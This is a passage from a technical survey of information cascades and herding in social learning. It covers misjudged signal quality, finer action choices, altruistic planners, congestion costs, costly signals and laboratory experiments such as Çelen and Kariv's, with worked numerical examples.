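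In the binary model with p = 0.7, someone who mistakes each of ten matching actions for an independent signal reaches odds of about 4,800 to 1, although the correct odds are 3.05 to 1. In *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), each person can pay a private cost to learn the correct interpretation of past actions before acting. Doing so is more valuable after a short run of identical early actions, because the mistaken reading is then especially harmful. *Learning to Unlearn* concludes that this option restores the pooling of information where confident false cascades would otherwise last. But a correct reading can't recover signals that the actions never revealed, and in the paper's rational benchmark the belief still freezes once actions stop being informative.

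### Misjudging how much others know

People may also be wrong about the quality of one another's signals. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* studies this error when signals are unbounded and everybody sees the full history. As before, the exponent α is larger when very strong signals are rarer. Suppose everyone interprets their own signal correctly but believes that other people's signals have exponent β.

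Let q be the small probability that the public belief gives to the state a herd has rejected. People expect dissent with a probability of roughly q^β, so each matching action lowers log q by about that much, and after n actions q is roughly n^(−1/β). The real chance of dissent depends on α. It is about q^α if the herd is wrong and q^(α+1) if it is right. After n actions these chances are

n^(−α/β) in a wrong herd, and n^(−(α+1)/β) in a right one.

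A herd can last forever only if the chances of dissent from it add up to a finite number, which requires an exponent below −1. So if β is below α, people overrate one another, and a wrong herd can last forever even though signals are unbounded. If β is at least α + 1, people underrate one another so much that even a right herd always breaks, and both actions continue forever. Between these values, wrong herds always end and right ones can last, so from some person on, everyone chooses the right action.

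Mild condescension even leads to better learning than a correct view of others. When α is 1 or more, people who judge one another correctly learn the truth, but their expected number of mistakes is infinite. With mild condescension, where β exceeds α by less than 1, that number is finite. Each person gives too little weight to the past and so does slightly worse, but their action reveals more of their own signal to everyone who follows.

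These results also qualify Bohren's conclusion that small errors are harmless. In Bohren's model the correct belief lies strictly between the two thresholds, but here it lies exactly on one of them, so even slightly overestimating how common others' strong signals are can lead to a permanent wrong herd. The difference arises because Bohren's uninformed people keep supplying evidence at a steady rate, which outweighs a small bias. When everyone sees the past, the flow of new evidence falls toward zero as the public belief approaches certainty, so even a small bias can outweigh it.

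Other models of misjudgement also differ on whether small errors prevent learning. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts Bohren and Hauser's (2021) general framework, in which people still learn despite small errors, with work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in which slightly misunderstanding other people's preferences can stop a crowd from pooling its information.

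## Would finer choices or more independent behaviour restore learning?

A crowd with bounded signals has enough evidence to find the truth, so a remedy has to make people's actions reveal more of that evidence. Possible remedies include giving people more actions to choose from, having them care about those who come later, having them sometimes ignore the crowd, or rewarding them for joining the minority. Some of these changes restore full learning, while others only move the point at which learning stops.

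### More actions

Suppose people can choose any number between 0 and 1, and lose the square of the distance between their number and the state. Their best choice is the probability they give to state 1. In the binary model with p = 0.7, two high signals raise the public belief to 0.845. A third person would choose 0.70 with a low signal and 0.93 with a high one, whereas with only two actions they would choose 1 in either case. Observers can work out every signal from the choices, so they learn as much as if they had seen the signals, and learning is full even though signals are bounded.

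Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for people's actions to converge to the best one in the true state. Bikhchandani and colleagues report from Lee's work that with a finite set of actions, a crowd can always settle on the wrong one. Even a gap in a continuous range of actions can stop learning. If nobody can choose a number between 0.4 and 0.6, and signals are right 52 percent of the time, two high signals take the public belief to 54 percent. The next person will then choose 0.6, the nearest available number, whether their belief is 52 or 56 percent, so their choice doesn't reveal their signal. Learning also fails with a continuous range if payoffs don't reward small adjustments, as in Banerjee's model.

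Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much a finite number of extra actions helps. In their model, actions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the loss is again the squared distance, and people who are indifferent follow their own signal. They measure long-run error as the root-mean-square distance between the crowd's final action and the true state, so a crowd that always stays at one half has an error of 0.5. The table uses p = 0.7. The lead is the number of signals for one state minus the number for the other.

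| Actions available | Lead at which learning stops | Public belief in the favoured state | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84.5% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 92.7% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 96.7% | 0.18 |
| 101 | 8 | 99.9% | 0.03 |

Adding a third action, 0.5, makes learning worse. The first person's belief is either 0.3 or 0.7, and both are closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1, so everyone chooses 0.5 and nobody reveals their signal. With five actions, the first person chooses 0.25 or 0.75, which reveals their signal.

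Whether finer choices help depends on how the spacing of the actions compares with how far one signal can move a belief. If signals are right only 51 percent of the time, even 49 actions bring no improvement over three. With 49 actions, the next one above one half is 0.521. A person switches to it only if their belief is above 51.04 percent, but one high signal raises their belief only to 51 percent.

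However finely the actions are spaced, the highest one is best for a whole range of beliefs just below certainty. Once the public belief is far enough into that range, no bounded signal can move a person's belief out of it. With a larger finite set of actions, learning therefore still stops, but at a better point. Only a continuous range of actions with suitable payoffs gives full learning.

With more than two states, adding one action can sometimes restore full learning. In an example by Chen, learning can fail for the same reason as in the earlier three-state example with a safe action. Investors who buy an asset gain 1 if it is undervalued or if it is overvalued, since they can then ride the bubble, and lose 1 if it is fairly valued. Investors who don't buy gain nothing. From some starting beliefs, everyone buys forever.

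Chen then lets investors sell a small amount, which gains 2 if the asset is overvalued and loses 2 otherwise. With this option, learning succeeds from every starting belief. Investors with very high signals sell, so buying can last forever only if the crowd has ruled out overvaluation. Signals can separate the other two states as sharply as necessary. Bounded signals could not do this, so the result does not carry over to the two-state model.

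### Caring about those who come later

Smith and colleagues ask what a planner would tell people to do if the planner gave each person's payoff δ times as much weight as the previous person's, with δ below 1. Setting δ to zero gives the standard model.

For binary signals, the best plan is for everyone to follow their own signal until one state has a large enough lead, and then for everyone to copy. Smith and colleagues do not tabulate the required lead, but it follows from their model and is shown below for p = 0.7.

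| δ | Lead at which copying starts | Chance that the herd is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.1% |

With δ = 0.99 and a lead of five signals for state 1, the plan requires a person with a low signal to take action 0, even though they know it has only a 3.3 percent chance of being right.

Smith and colleagues prove that, with bounded signals, the cascade region shrinks as δ rises but never disappears while δ is below 1. Close to certainty, the expected loss from making one more person follow their own signal stays roughly constant, while the possible benefit falls towards zero because the crowd is less and less likely to be wrong. Some herding is therefore efficient, but selfish people start herding too early. The chance of a wrong herd tends to zero as δ approaches 1, but for any given δ below 1 the planner can only improve the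 point at which learning stops.

The planner also changes what people do before copying starts. In the example of the professor and the student, the strongest signal doubles the odds that ambitious work is the better choice. A selfish professor never writes an ambitious paper when the public belief in it is below one third, where the odds are 1/2. A professor who cares only about the student's payoff stops at one fifth, where the odds are 1/4. At that point, an ambitious paper written only on the strongest signals raises the odds from 1/4 to 1/2, just enough for the student's own signal to start affecting the student's choice.

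A selfish professor writes the ambitious paper when they think it has at least a 50 percent chance of being the better choice. For the altruistic professor, the required chance is 35 percent if the public belief is 25 percent, 42 percent if it is 50 percent, and 47 percent if it is 80 percent. The altruistic professor therefore requires a higher chance for an action as the public belief in it rises. Smith and colleagues call this contrarianism and prove that it is efficient in an endless line under their log-concavity condition. When the public belief favours one action, people take the other less often, so later people learn more from seeing it.

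Smith and colleagues also show how payments could lead selfish people to follow the planner's policy. Ideally, each person would receive the value that their action adds for later people, but this depends on the true state, which the planner can't see. The next person's action is evidence about the state because they have their own signal, so the payment can depend on both people's actions. With two actions, and provided that high signals still lead to action 1, a person receives more if their successor copies them. Smith and colleagues compare this to academics being rewarded for citations. Although there is already too much copying, the payment goes to the person copied, who is more likely to be copied if their action was well founded. The payments carry out the planner's policy, so the cascade region is the same as under that policy.

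There is some evidence that people behave this way without payments. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which March and Ziegelmeyer found contrarian behaviour among altruistic participants.

### Ignoring the crowd now and then

Learning can be complete with two actions and binary signals if a few people ignore the crowd. Bohren's model also had such people, but their share and their error rate were constant. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) lets the share fall over time. The person in place t follows only their own signal with probability p_t, and otherwise makes the best use of their signal and all the earlier actions. Everyone knows these probabilities, but not which people ignored the crowd.

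Suppose the crowd is copying action 1 and p = 0.7. Only people who ignore the crowd and have a low signal take action 0. Person t does so with probability 0.7 × p_t if the herd is wrong and 0.3 × p_t if it is right. Dissent is therefore more than twice as common in a wrong herd, so later people can eventually tell whether the herd is wrong by counting dissenters.

The share has to fall at the right speed. If it stays above a fixed level, the people who ignore the crowd go on making mistakes at a fixed rate. If it falls so fast that the probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many people ever ignore the crowd, and a wrong herd can outlast them. Peres and colleagues prove that the best choice is close to p_t = c/t for a suitable constant c, and that the chance that person t is wrong can then fall like κ/t, but no faster. Writing R for p/(1 − p) and D for (R − 1)/ln R, the constant is

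κ = 1 / [1 + D(ln D − 1)].

When signals are right with probability p = 2/3, κ is about 11.6. When p = 0.7, κ is about 7.2 and c is about 24. With p = 0.7, the thousandth person is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time, if the limiting formula is already accurate at that point. Only about 280 of the first million people need to ignore the crowd, including roughly the first 24.

At this rate, nearly all late mistakes come from the people who ignore the crowd. A smaller c would reduce their mistakes, but wrong herds would last longer and the overall error would fall more slowly than 1/t.

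This is full learning, since the chance of a mistake tends to zero. Unlike with unbounded signals, mistakes never end, because the chances κ/t have an infinite sum. No herd forms in the strict sense, although dissent becomes very rare.

People who ignore the crowd do worse for themselves, so they need a reason to do it. One possible reason is overconfidence. In an example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the second person slightly overrates their own signal, and everyone else knows this. When the first two signals differ, that person follows their own signal instead of tossing a coin, so the first two actions both reveal signals. With p = 0.7, this raises the chance that the crowd ends up right from 75.3 to 80.6 percent. But slight overconfidence stops affecting actions once the public belief is strong. Peres and colleagues note that in a model by Bernardo and Welch, wrong cascades can still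 last if overconfident people give the crowd any weight, and full learning requires some people to give it none.

Another proposal, which Peres and colleagues attribute to Sgroi, is to make the first few people follow their own signals. The public belief would then be more accurate when learning stops, but even in an endless line there would still be a fixed chance that people settle on the wrong choice.

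### Rewarding the minority

A person may also avoid a popular choice because it is crowded. Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014), in *Congested Observational Learning*, add this cost to the standard model with bounded signals. In one version, a person gains 1 for a correct action and loses k times the share of earlier people who took the same action. If z is the share who took action 1, a person takes action 1 when their belief in state 1 is at least

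1/2 + k(z − 1/2).

During a run of action 1, z rises towards 1 and the required belief rises towards (1 + k)/2. If k is at least 1, the required belief eventually exceeds any belief short of certainty, so every run must end. Because z changes by smaller and smaller amounts, the required belief keeps returning to levels at which people's signals affect their choice. Eyster and colleagues prove that learning is then complete, even though there may be many long stretches in which nobody reveals anything.

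If k is below 1, people can still herd forever. With k = 1/2, for example, the required belief never exceeds 75 percent. In the binary model with p = 0.7, learning then stops at a lead of three signals and a public belief of 92.7 percent, instead of 84.5 percent. With k = 0.9 it stops at 98.6 percent.

Preventing herds is not enough for full learning. If the cost of an action is k times the number of earlier people who took it, rather than k times their share, no herd can last, because the cost of the popular action grows without limit. But each action now changes the required belief by a fixed amount. When the public belief is extreme, signals matter only if the required belief falls within a narrow range, and a fixed step can skip over that range. People then switch between the two actions only to avoid the crowd, and the public belief stops changing.

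The stopping point can still be much better than in the standard model. With signals that are right two times in three, the public belief never exceeds 80 percent when there is no congestion cost. With a cost of k = 0.1, it settles above 96 percent or below 4 percent, and with k = 0.01, above 99.6 percent or below 0.4 percent. A smaller cost makes the final belief more confident because it changes the required belief in smaller steps, but each run then takes longer to break.

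Eyster and colleagues suggest that a planner could create the right costs by taxing popular actions and returning the money to the population. Everyone would then choose correctly in the long run. The planner in Smith and colleagues' model accepts some wrong herds because the benefits of ending them would come in the distant future, to which the planner gives less weight.

Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, use the same kind of payoff but make people pay for their signals. A signal is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the two actions without it. When the crowd is confident, nobody buys signals, but the popular action becomes steadily less attractive until people are close to indifference. Buying a signal may then be worthwhile again, even though nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

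With normally distributed signals whose cost depends on their precision, Ivanik and Lukyanov find that learning is complete if and only if k is at least 1 and the cost of a weak signal shrinks faster than the square root of its precision. A cost proportional to precision meets this condition.

A fixed fee for each signal rules out full learning. The expected number of purchases is at most q(1 − q)/F², where q is the starting belief and F is the fee. If the starting belief is one half and the fee is 5 percent of the gain from a correct action, the expected number of signals bought in total is at most 100, however long the line. This follows from the earlier limit on the belief's squared steps, because a signal worth at least F to its buyer must move the public belief by a root-mean-square distance of at least F.

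Learning also depends on how people measure popularity. In one of Ivanik and Lukyanov's examples, learning is complete if popularity is an action's share of all past actions. If the latest action instead has a large fixed weight, the first action changes popularity so much that nobody afterwards finds a signal worth buying. People then alternate between the two actions forever, as they do when the cost depends on numbers.

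A reward for being in the minority can restore full learning, but if the reward is too large, some people knowingly take the wrong action to avoid the crowd. Once people are certain of the truth, the share who choose correctly settles at 1/2 + 1/(2k), which is everyone if k is 1 but only three quarters if k is 2.

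## Can a fading herd be told apart from a stopped one, and does it matter?

A fading herd and a stopped one look the same from outside, because in both everyone takes the same action. They differ in how they respond to new public evidence. In a limit cascade, the public belief is practically at the edge of the cascade region, so even very weak evidence against the herd makes some private signals matter again. In the binary model, the belief is further inside the region, and evidence too weak to bring it back to the edge doesn't change what anyone does.

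### A public report

Two of the earlier crowds can be compared fairly because each settles on the right action 75 percent of the time. The first has the signals that produce the halving rule with a = ln 3, and its public odds approach 3, which is also its edge. The second has binary signals that are right 63.4 percent of the time, and its public odds stop at 3, well past its edge of 1.73.

Suppose both crowds have settled on action 1, and somebody then publishes a report that is right 52.6 percent of the time. If the report favours state 0, it lowers the odds on state 1 from 3 to 2.7. That is still well above 1.73, so the stopped crowd keeps copying. In the fading crowd, people with the strongest evidence against state 1 now act on it. The next person takes action 0 with probability 7.7 percent if the herd is wrong and 2.7 percent if it is right. The odds must again converge to 3 or 1/3,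 so by the usual martingale calculation, about 11 percent of wrong herds eventually reverse, but only 1.4 percent of right ones do.

If the report favours state 1, it raises the fading crowd's odds to 3.33. This is past the edge, so even this weak evidence stops learning outright and turns the fading herd into a stopped one.

| Accuracy of the public report | Fading crowd ends up right | Stopped crowd ends up right |
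|---|---|---|
| no report | 75% | 75% |
| 52.6% | 76.0% | 75% |
| 60% | 78.8% | 75% |
| 63.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The difference disappears once the report is as accurate as one person's signal in the stopped crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a similar standard, calling a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal, as accurate as a single person's, could lead the next person to use their own signal again. Both crowds are fragile in this sense.

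Learning can also stop when signals are smooth, but the belief may then be close to the edge of the cascade region. In the altered version of Herrera and Hörner's example, a cascade leaves the odds at most about 15 percent above that edge, so an unfavourable report that is right 53.5 percent of the time would restart learning.

Publishing a report too early can also do harm. In the binary model with p = 0.7, where indifferent people toss a coin, a report that is right 71 percent of the time outweighs any single private signal. If it appears before anyone has acted, everyone follows it, and the crowd is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent without a report. If it appears after a cascade has begun, the crowd ends up right 83.7 percent of the time, because the report adds to what the first few people revealed.

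### When the state itself may have changed

Even the possibility that the state has changed can be enough to overturn a herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a herd of 100 people in the binary model. Before the next person acts, there is a 10 percent chance that the state is redrawn, and so a 5 percent chance that it is now different. They calculate that the crowd switches to the other action with a probability of slightly more than 9.35 percent, nearly twice the chance that the state has changed. They call such switches fads.

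Their figure is consistent with signals that are right 90 percent of the time. The possible change lowers the public belief from 94.0 to 89.6 percent, just below the 90 percent threshold, so the next person follows their own signal. Two contrary signals in a row then start the opposite cascade, which happens with probability 9.35 percent.

With p = 0.7, however, the belief falls only from 75.3 to 72.8 percent, which is still above the 70 percent threshold, so everyone goes on copying. In this model, a 10 percent chance of a fresh draw breaks the herd only if signals are right at least 88.7 percent of the time. A fading herd has no margin above a threshold, so any chance of a fresh draw, however small, makes some private signals matter again.

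### Can data tell them apart?

Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that the choice between bounded and unbounded signals matters in applied work. Nobody can tell from data whether very strong signals are absent or merely very rare, so they regard either assumption as acceptable and choose between them for convenience. A researcher who could inspect the private signals of 3,000 people and found none above a certain strength could be 95 percent confident that such signals reach fewer than one person in a thousand. But asymptotic learning requires only that such signals are possible, however rare. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a 1996 survey by Gale, who pointed out that very slow learning may look the same as no learning.

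It is also hard to tell a fading herd from a stopped one by watching what people do. In the fading crowd with a = ln 3, once ten people in a row have taken the same action, the chance that anyone will ever break the run is about 0.08 percent. A researcher would have to follow more than 1,200 such crowds to expect a single dissenter. Even then, the dissenter might be someone in a stopped crowd who made a mistake.

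Ban and Koren are more hopeful about short runs. Using Herrera and Hörner's symmetric family, they calculate that the next person has a 0.8 percent chance of breaking a run of eight matching actions if the best private signals are right 77 percent of the time, and a 5.6 percent chance if signals are unbounded. But they weight the two states equally, although eight matching actions have made one of them much more likely. Weighting by the public belief gives 0.6 and 0.9 percent. A researcher would need about five thousand crowds that each began with eight matching actions to tell these two probabilities apart reliably.

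One model may still be preferable in a given application. Many real signals, such as a course grade or a one-word verdict on a film, take only a few values, and Bikhchandani and colleagues expect true cascades in those cases. Coarse perception alone can also turn a fading herd into a stopped one, as in the earlier example of rounding to the nearest tenth.

The argument that the data can't distinguish a fading herd from a stopped one is strongest when the data include only actions. A weak public report would distinguish the two crowds above, if enough crowds received one. An experimenter can also ask people what they would have done with a different signal.

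### When signals cost money

If people must pay a small fee to see their own signal, much of the difference between a fading herd and a stopped one disappears. In the binary model, only the first person would pay. The signal is worth nothing to the second person, because it would either agree with the first action and not change their choice, or disagree and leave them indifferent. Everyone copies the first person, so with p = 0.7 the crowd is right 70 percent of the time.

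With smooth signals, more people buy a signal before buying stops. A signal's value is how much it raises a person's chance of choosing correctly. In the fading crowd with a = ln 3, that is 13.4 percentage points for the first person. Along an unbroken run, it is 3.2 points for the second, 0.75 for the third, 0.18 for the fourth and 0.045 for the fifth. The value falls by about three quarters each time because a contrary signal becomes half as likely to change the person's choice, and the gain from changing it also falls by about half.

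If the fee is a thousandth of the value of a correct choice, the fifth person in the run will not pay it. They copy without looking, so the public belief stays where it is and nobody after them pays either. In the unbounded example with densities 2x and 2(1 − x), a signal is worth 1/(4(n + 1)²) after n matching actions, which drops below the fee when n reaches 15.

| Signals | Matching actions before buying stops | Public belief at that point |
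|---|---|---|
| Binary, right 63.4% of the time | 1 | 63.4% |
| Halving rule, a = ln 3 | 4 | 73.7% |
| Unbounded | 15 | 96.9% |

Once signals have a cost, all three herds stop completely, including the one that was certain to reach the truth when signals were free. Bikhchandani and colleagues find the same pattern across several models. Asymptotic learning still occurs only if infinitely many people can get informative signals at costs arbitrarily close to zero.

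Learning can also stop when people choose from a continuous range of actions. In a model by Burguet and Vives (2000), which the survey describes, people estimate a quantity and choose how precise a signal to buy, where precision is one divided by the variance. If the public estimate has precision ρ, a little more precision reduces the expected squared error at a rate of 1/ρ². People stop buying once this rate is below k, the cost per unit of the first bit of precision. Small purchases therefore can't raise the precision of the public estimate beyond about 1/√k, and learning is complete only if k is zero.

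Charging people to see earlier actions can have the opposite effect. People early in the line have few actions to look at, so they act on their own signals instead of paying. Those who come later find a record worth paying for.

### Separating herds from cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt ran the first well-known cascade experiment, published in 1997. Participants drew coloured balls from an urn as private signals and guessed in turn which urn was in use. Cascades formed, but with two-valued signals, theory predicts a cascade whenever there is a lasting herd, so this kind of experiment can't do much to distinguish cascades from herds. When a participant's own ball agrees with the crowd, their guess doesn't show whether they would have followed the crowd if the ball had disagreed.

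Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, dealt with this by using continuous signals and asking participants for a cutoff instead of an action. Participants chose the cutoff before seeing their own signal, a number between −10 and 10, and the computer took action A for them if the number was above it. Çelen and colleagues later used the same procedure again.

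Someone who chooses a cutoff of −10 has committed to action A whatever their number is, which is cascade behaviour. Someone who chooses −8 and ends up with A has joined the herd, but would have left it if their number had been below −8. Both take the same action, so only the cutoff distinguishes them.

In theory, the second person's cutoff after action A is −5, as it is when people see only their predecessor. When the whole history is visible, a second action A shows that the second person's number was above −5, and so 2.5 on average, which moves the next cutoff to −7.5. If everyone keeps choosing A, the next cutoffs are −8.75 and −9.38, following the same halving rule as before, and the cutoff never reaches −10. Perfectly rational participants would therefore form herds but never cascades, and anyone who chose −10 or 10 would be relying on the crowd too much.

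Çelen and Kariv explained their data with a model in which people allow for errors in earlier decisions. Their follow-up, *An Experimental Test of Observational Learning Under Imperfect Information*, reports that a generalised form of Bayesian behaviour fits well enough when people can see the whole history of decisions, but fails when they can see only their predecessor's.

A herd responds much less to dissent when people know that some choices are errors. Suppose one person in five chooses at random and everybody knows this. After four people have taken action A, the best cutoff is −8.9, close to the −9.4 without errors. If the fifth person then takes action B, the next cutoff is −6.0, whereas without errors it would be +0.3. The dissenter may have made a mistake, so the overturning principle no longer holds and a herd can survive an isolated dissenter.

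### How far people are from Bayesian

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that people rely too much on their own signals. When following others would have paid better, participants stuck with their own signal more often than not. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would do so at any odds above 1 to 1.

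Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker did, using a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated the payoff from each choice using how often each state and signal happened to occur in the experiments, although the participants had been told the true probabilities. Chance variation made his estimates unreliable, and in four treatments they implied that the first person in line should go against their own signal.

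To see how much this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated the choices of imaginary players who made some mistakes but judged the evidence correctly. These players followed others in 88 percent of the cases where they should have. Weizsäcker's method gave a figure of 61 percent, so it made unbiased players look biased.

| When going against one's own signal pays | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
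|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that are right | 44% | 60% |
| Odds at which the average person switches | about 2 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |

Participants followed their own signals 92 percent of the time when they should have. Their mistakes also cost them fairly little. They earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals. The corrected figures are still inconsistent with fully rational behaviour, but they show that participants were moderately good at learning from others.

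People do better when the inference is simple. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015), each participant saw all the earlier entries and estimated the sum of everyone's signals so far, including their own. The rational solution was to add their own signal to the last entry, which already included all the earlier signals. About 75 percent of participants did this. Because participants entered a number instead of choosing between two actions, no cascade should form, and the experiment tests whether people understand redundant information.

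### What the mistakes do to the theory

A moderate bias towards one's own signal should help the crowd. Suppose everyone goes against their own signal only at odds above 1.6 to 1, and everyone knows this. In the binary model with p = 0.7, people who would have tossed a coin now follow their own signals, which raises the crowd's accuracy from 75.3 to 84.5 percent. In the fading crowd with a = ln 3, the edge moves from odds of 3 to about 4.7, and accuracy rises from 75 to 82 percent. Learning still stops or fades before the crowd reaches the truth.

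Beliefs in the laboratory don't level off as the theory predicts. In a stopped herd, the hundredth matching action should add no information, and the herd should be as fragile as it was at the start. *Fragility of information cascades*, the experiment that Bohren cites, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their guesses. The more matching guesses they saw, the more strongly they believed in the state those guesses favoured. Some of this extra confidence may be reasonable, since people sometimes follow their own signals, which makes later guesses slightly informative. But it also makes a long herd harder to break than the theory predicts.

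Mistakes can even restore full learning if people make them less often when they are more serious. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues modelled players who behave this way. In the binary model with p = 0.7 and public odds of 3.05 in favour of state 1, someone with a low signal thinks action 1 is right with probability 57 percent, so action 0 would be only a small mistake. The more careful of the two kinds of player they considered takes action 0 about 12 percent of the time with a low signal, and almost never with a high one. Dissent is therefore more common in a wrong herd, as it is when a few people ignore the crowd, and observers can learn from it. The same is true at every public belief short of certainty, so the belief must converge to the truth. Purely random mistakes would not have this effect, because they would be equally common in both states.
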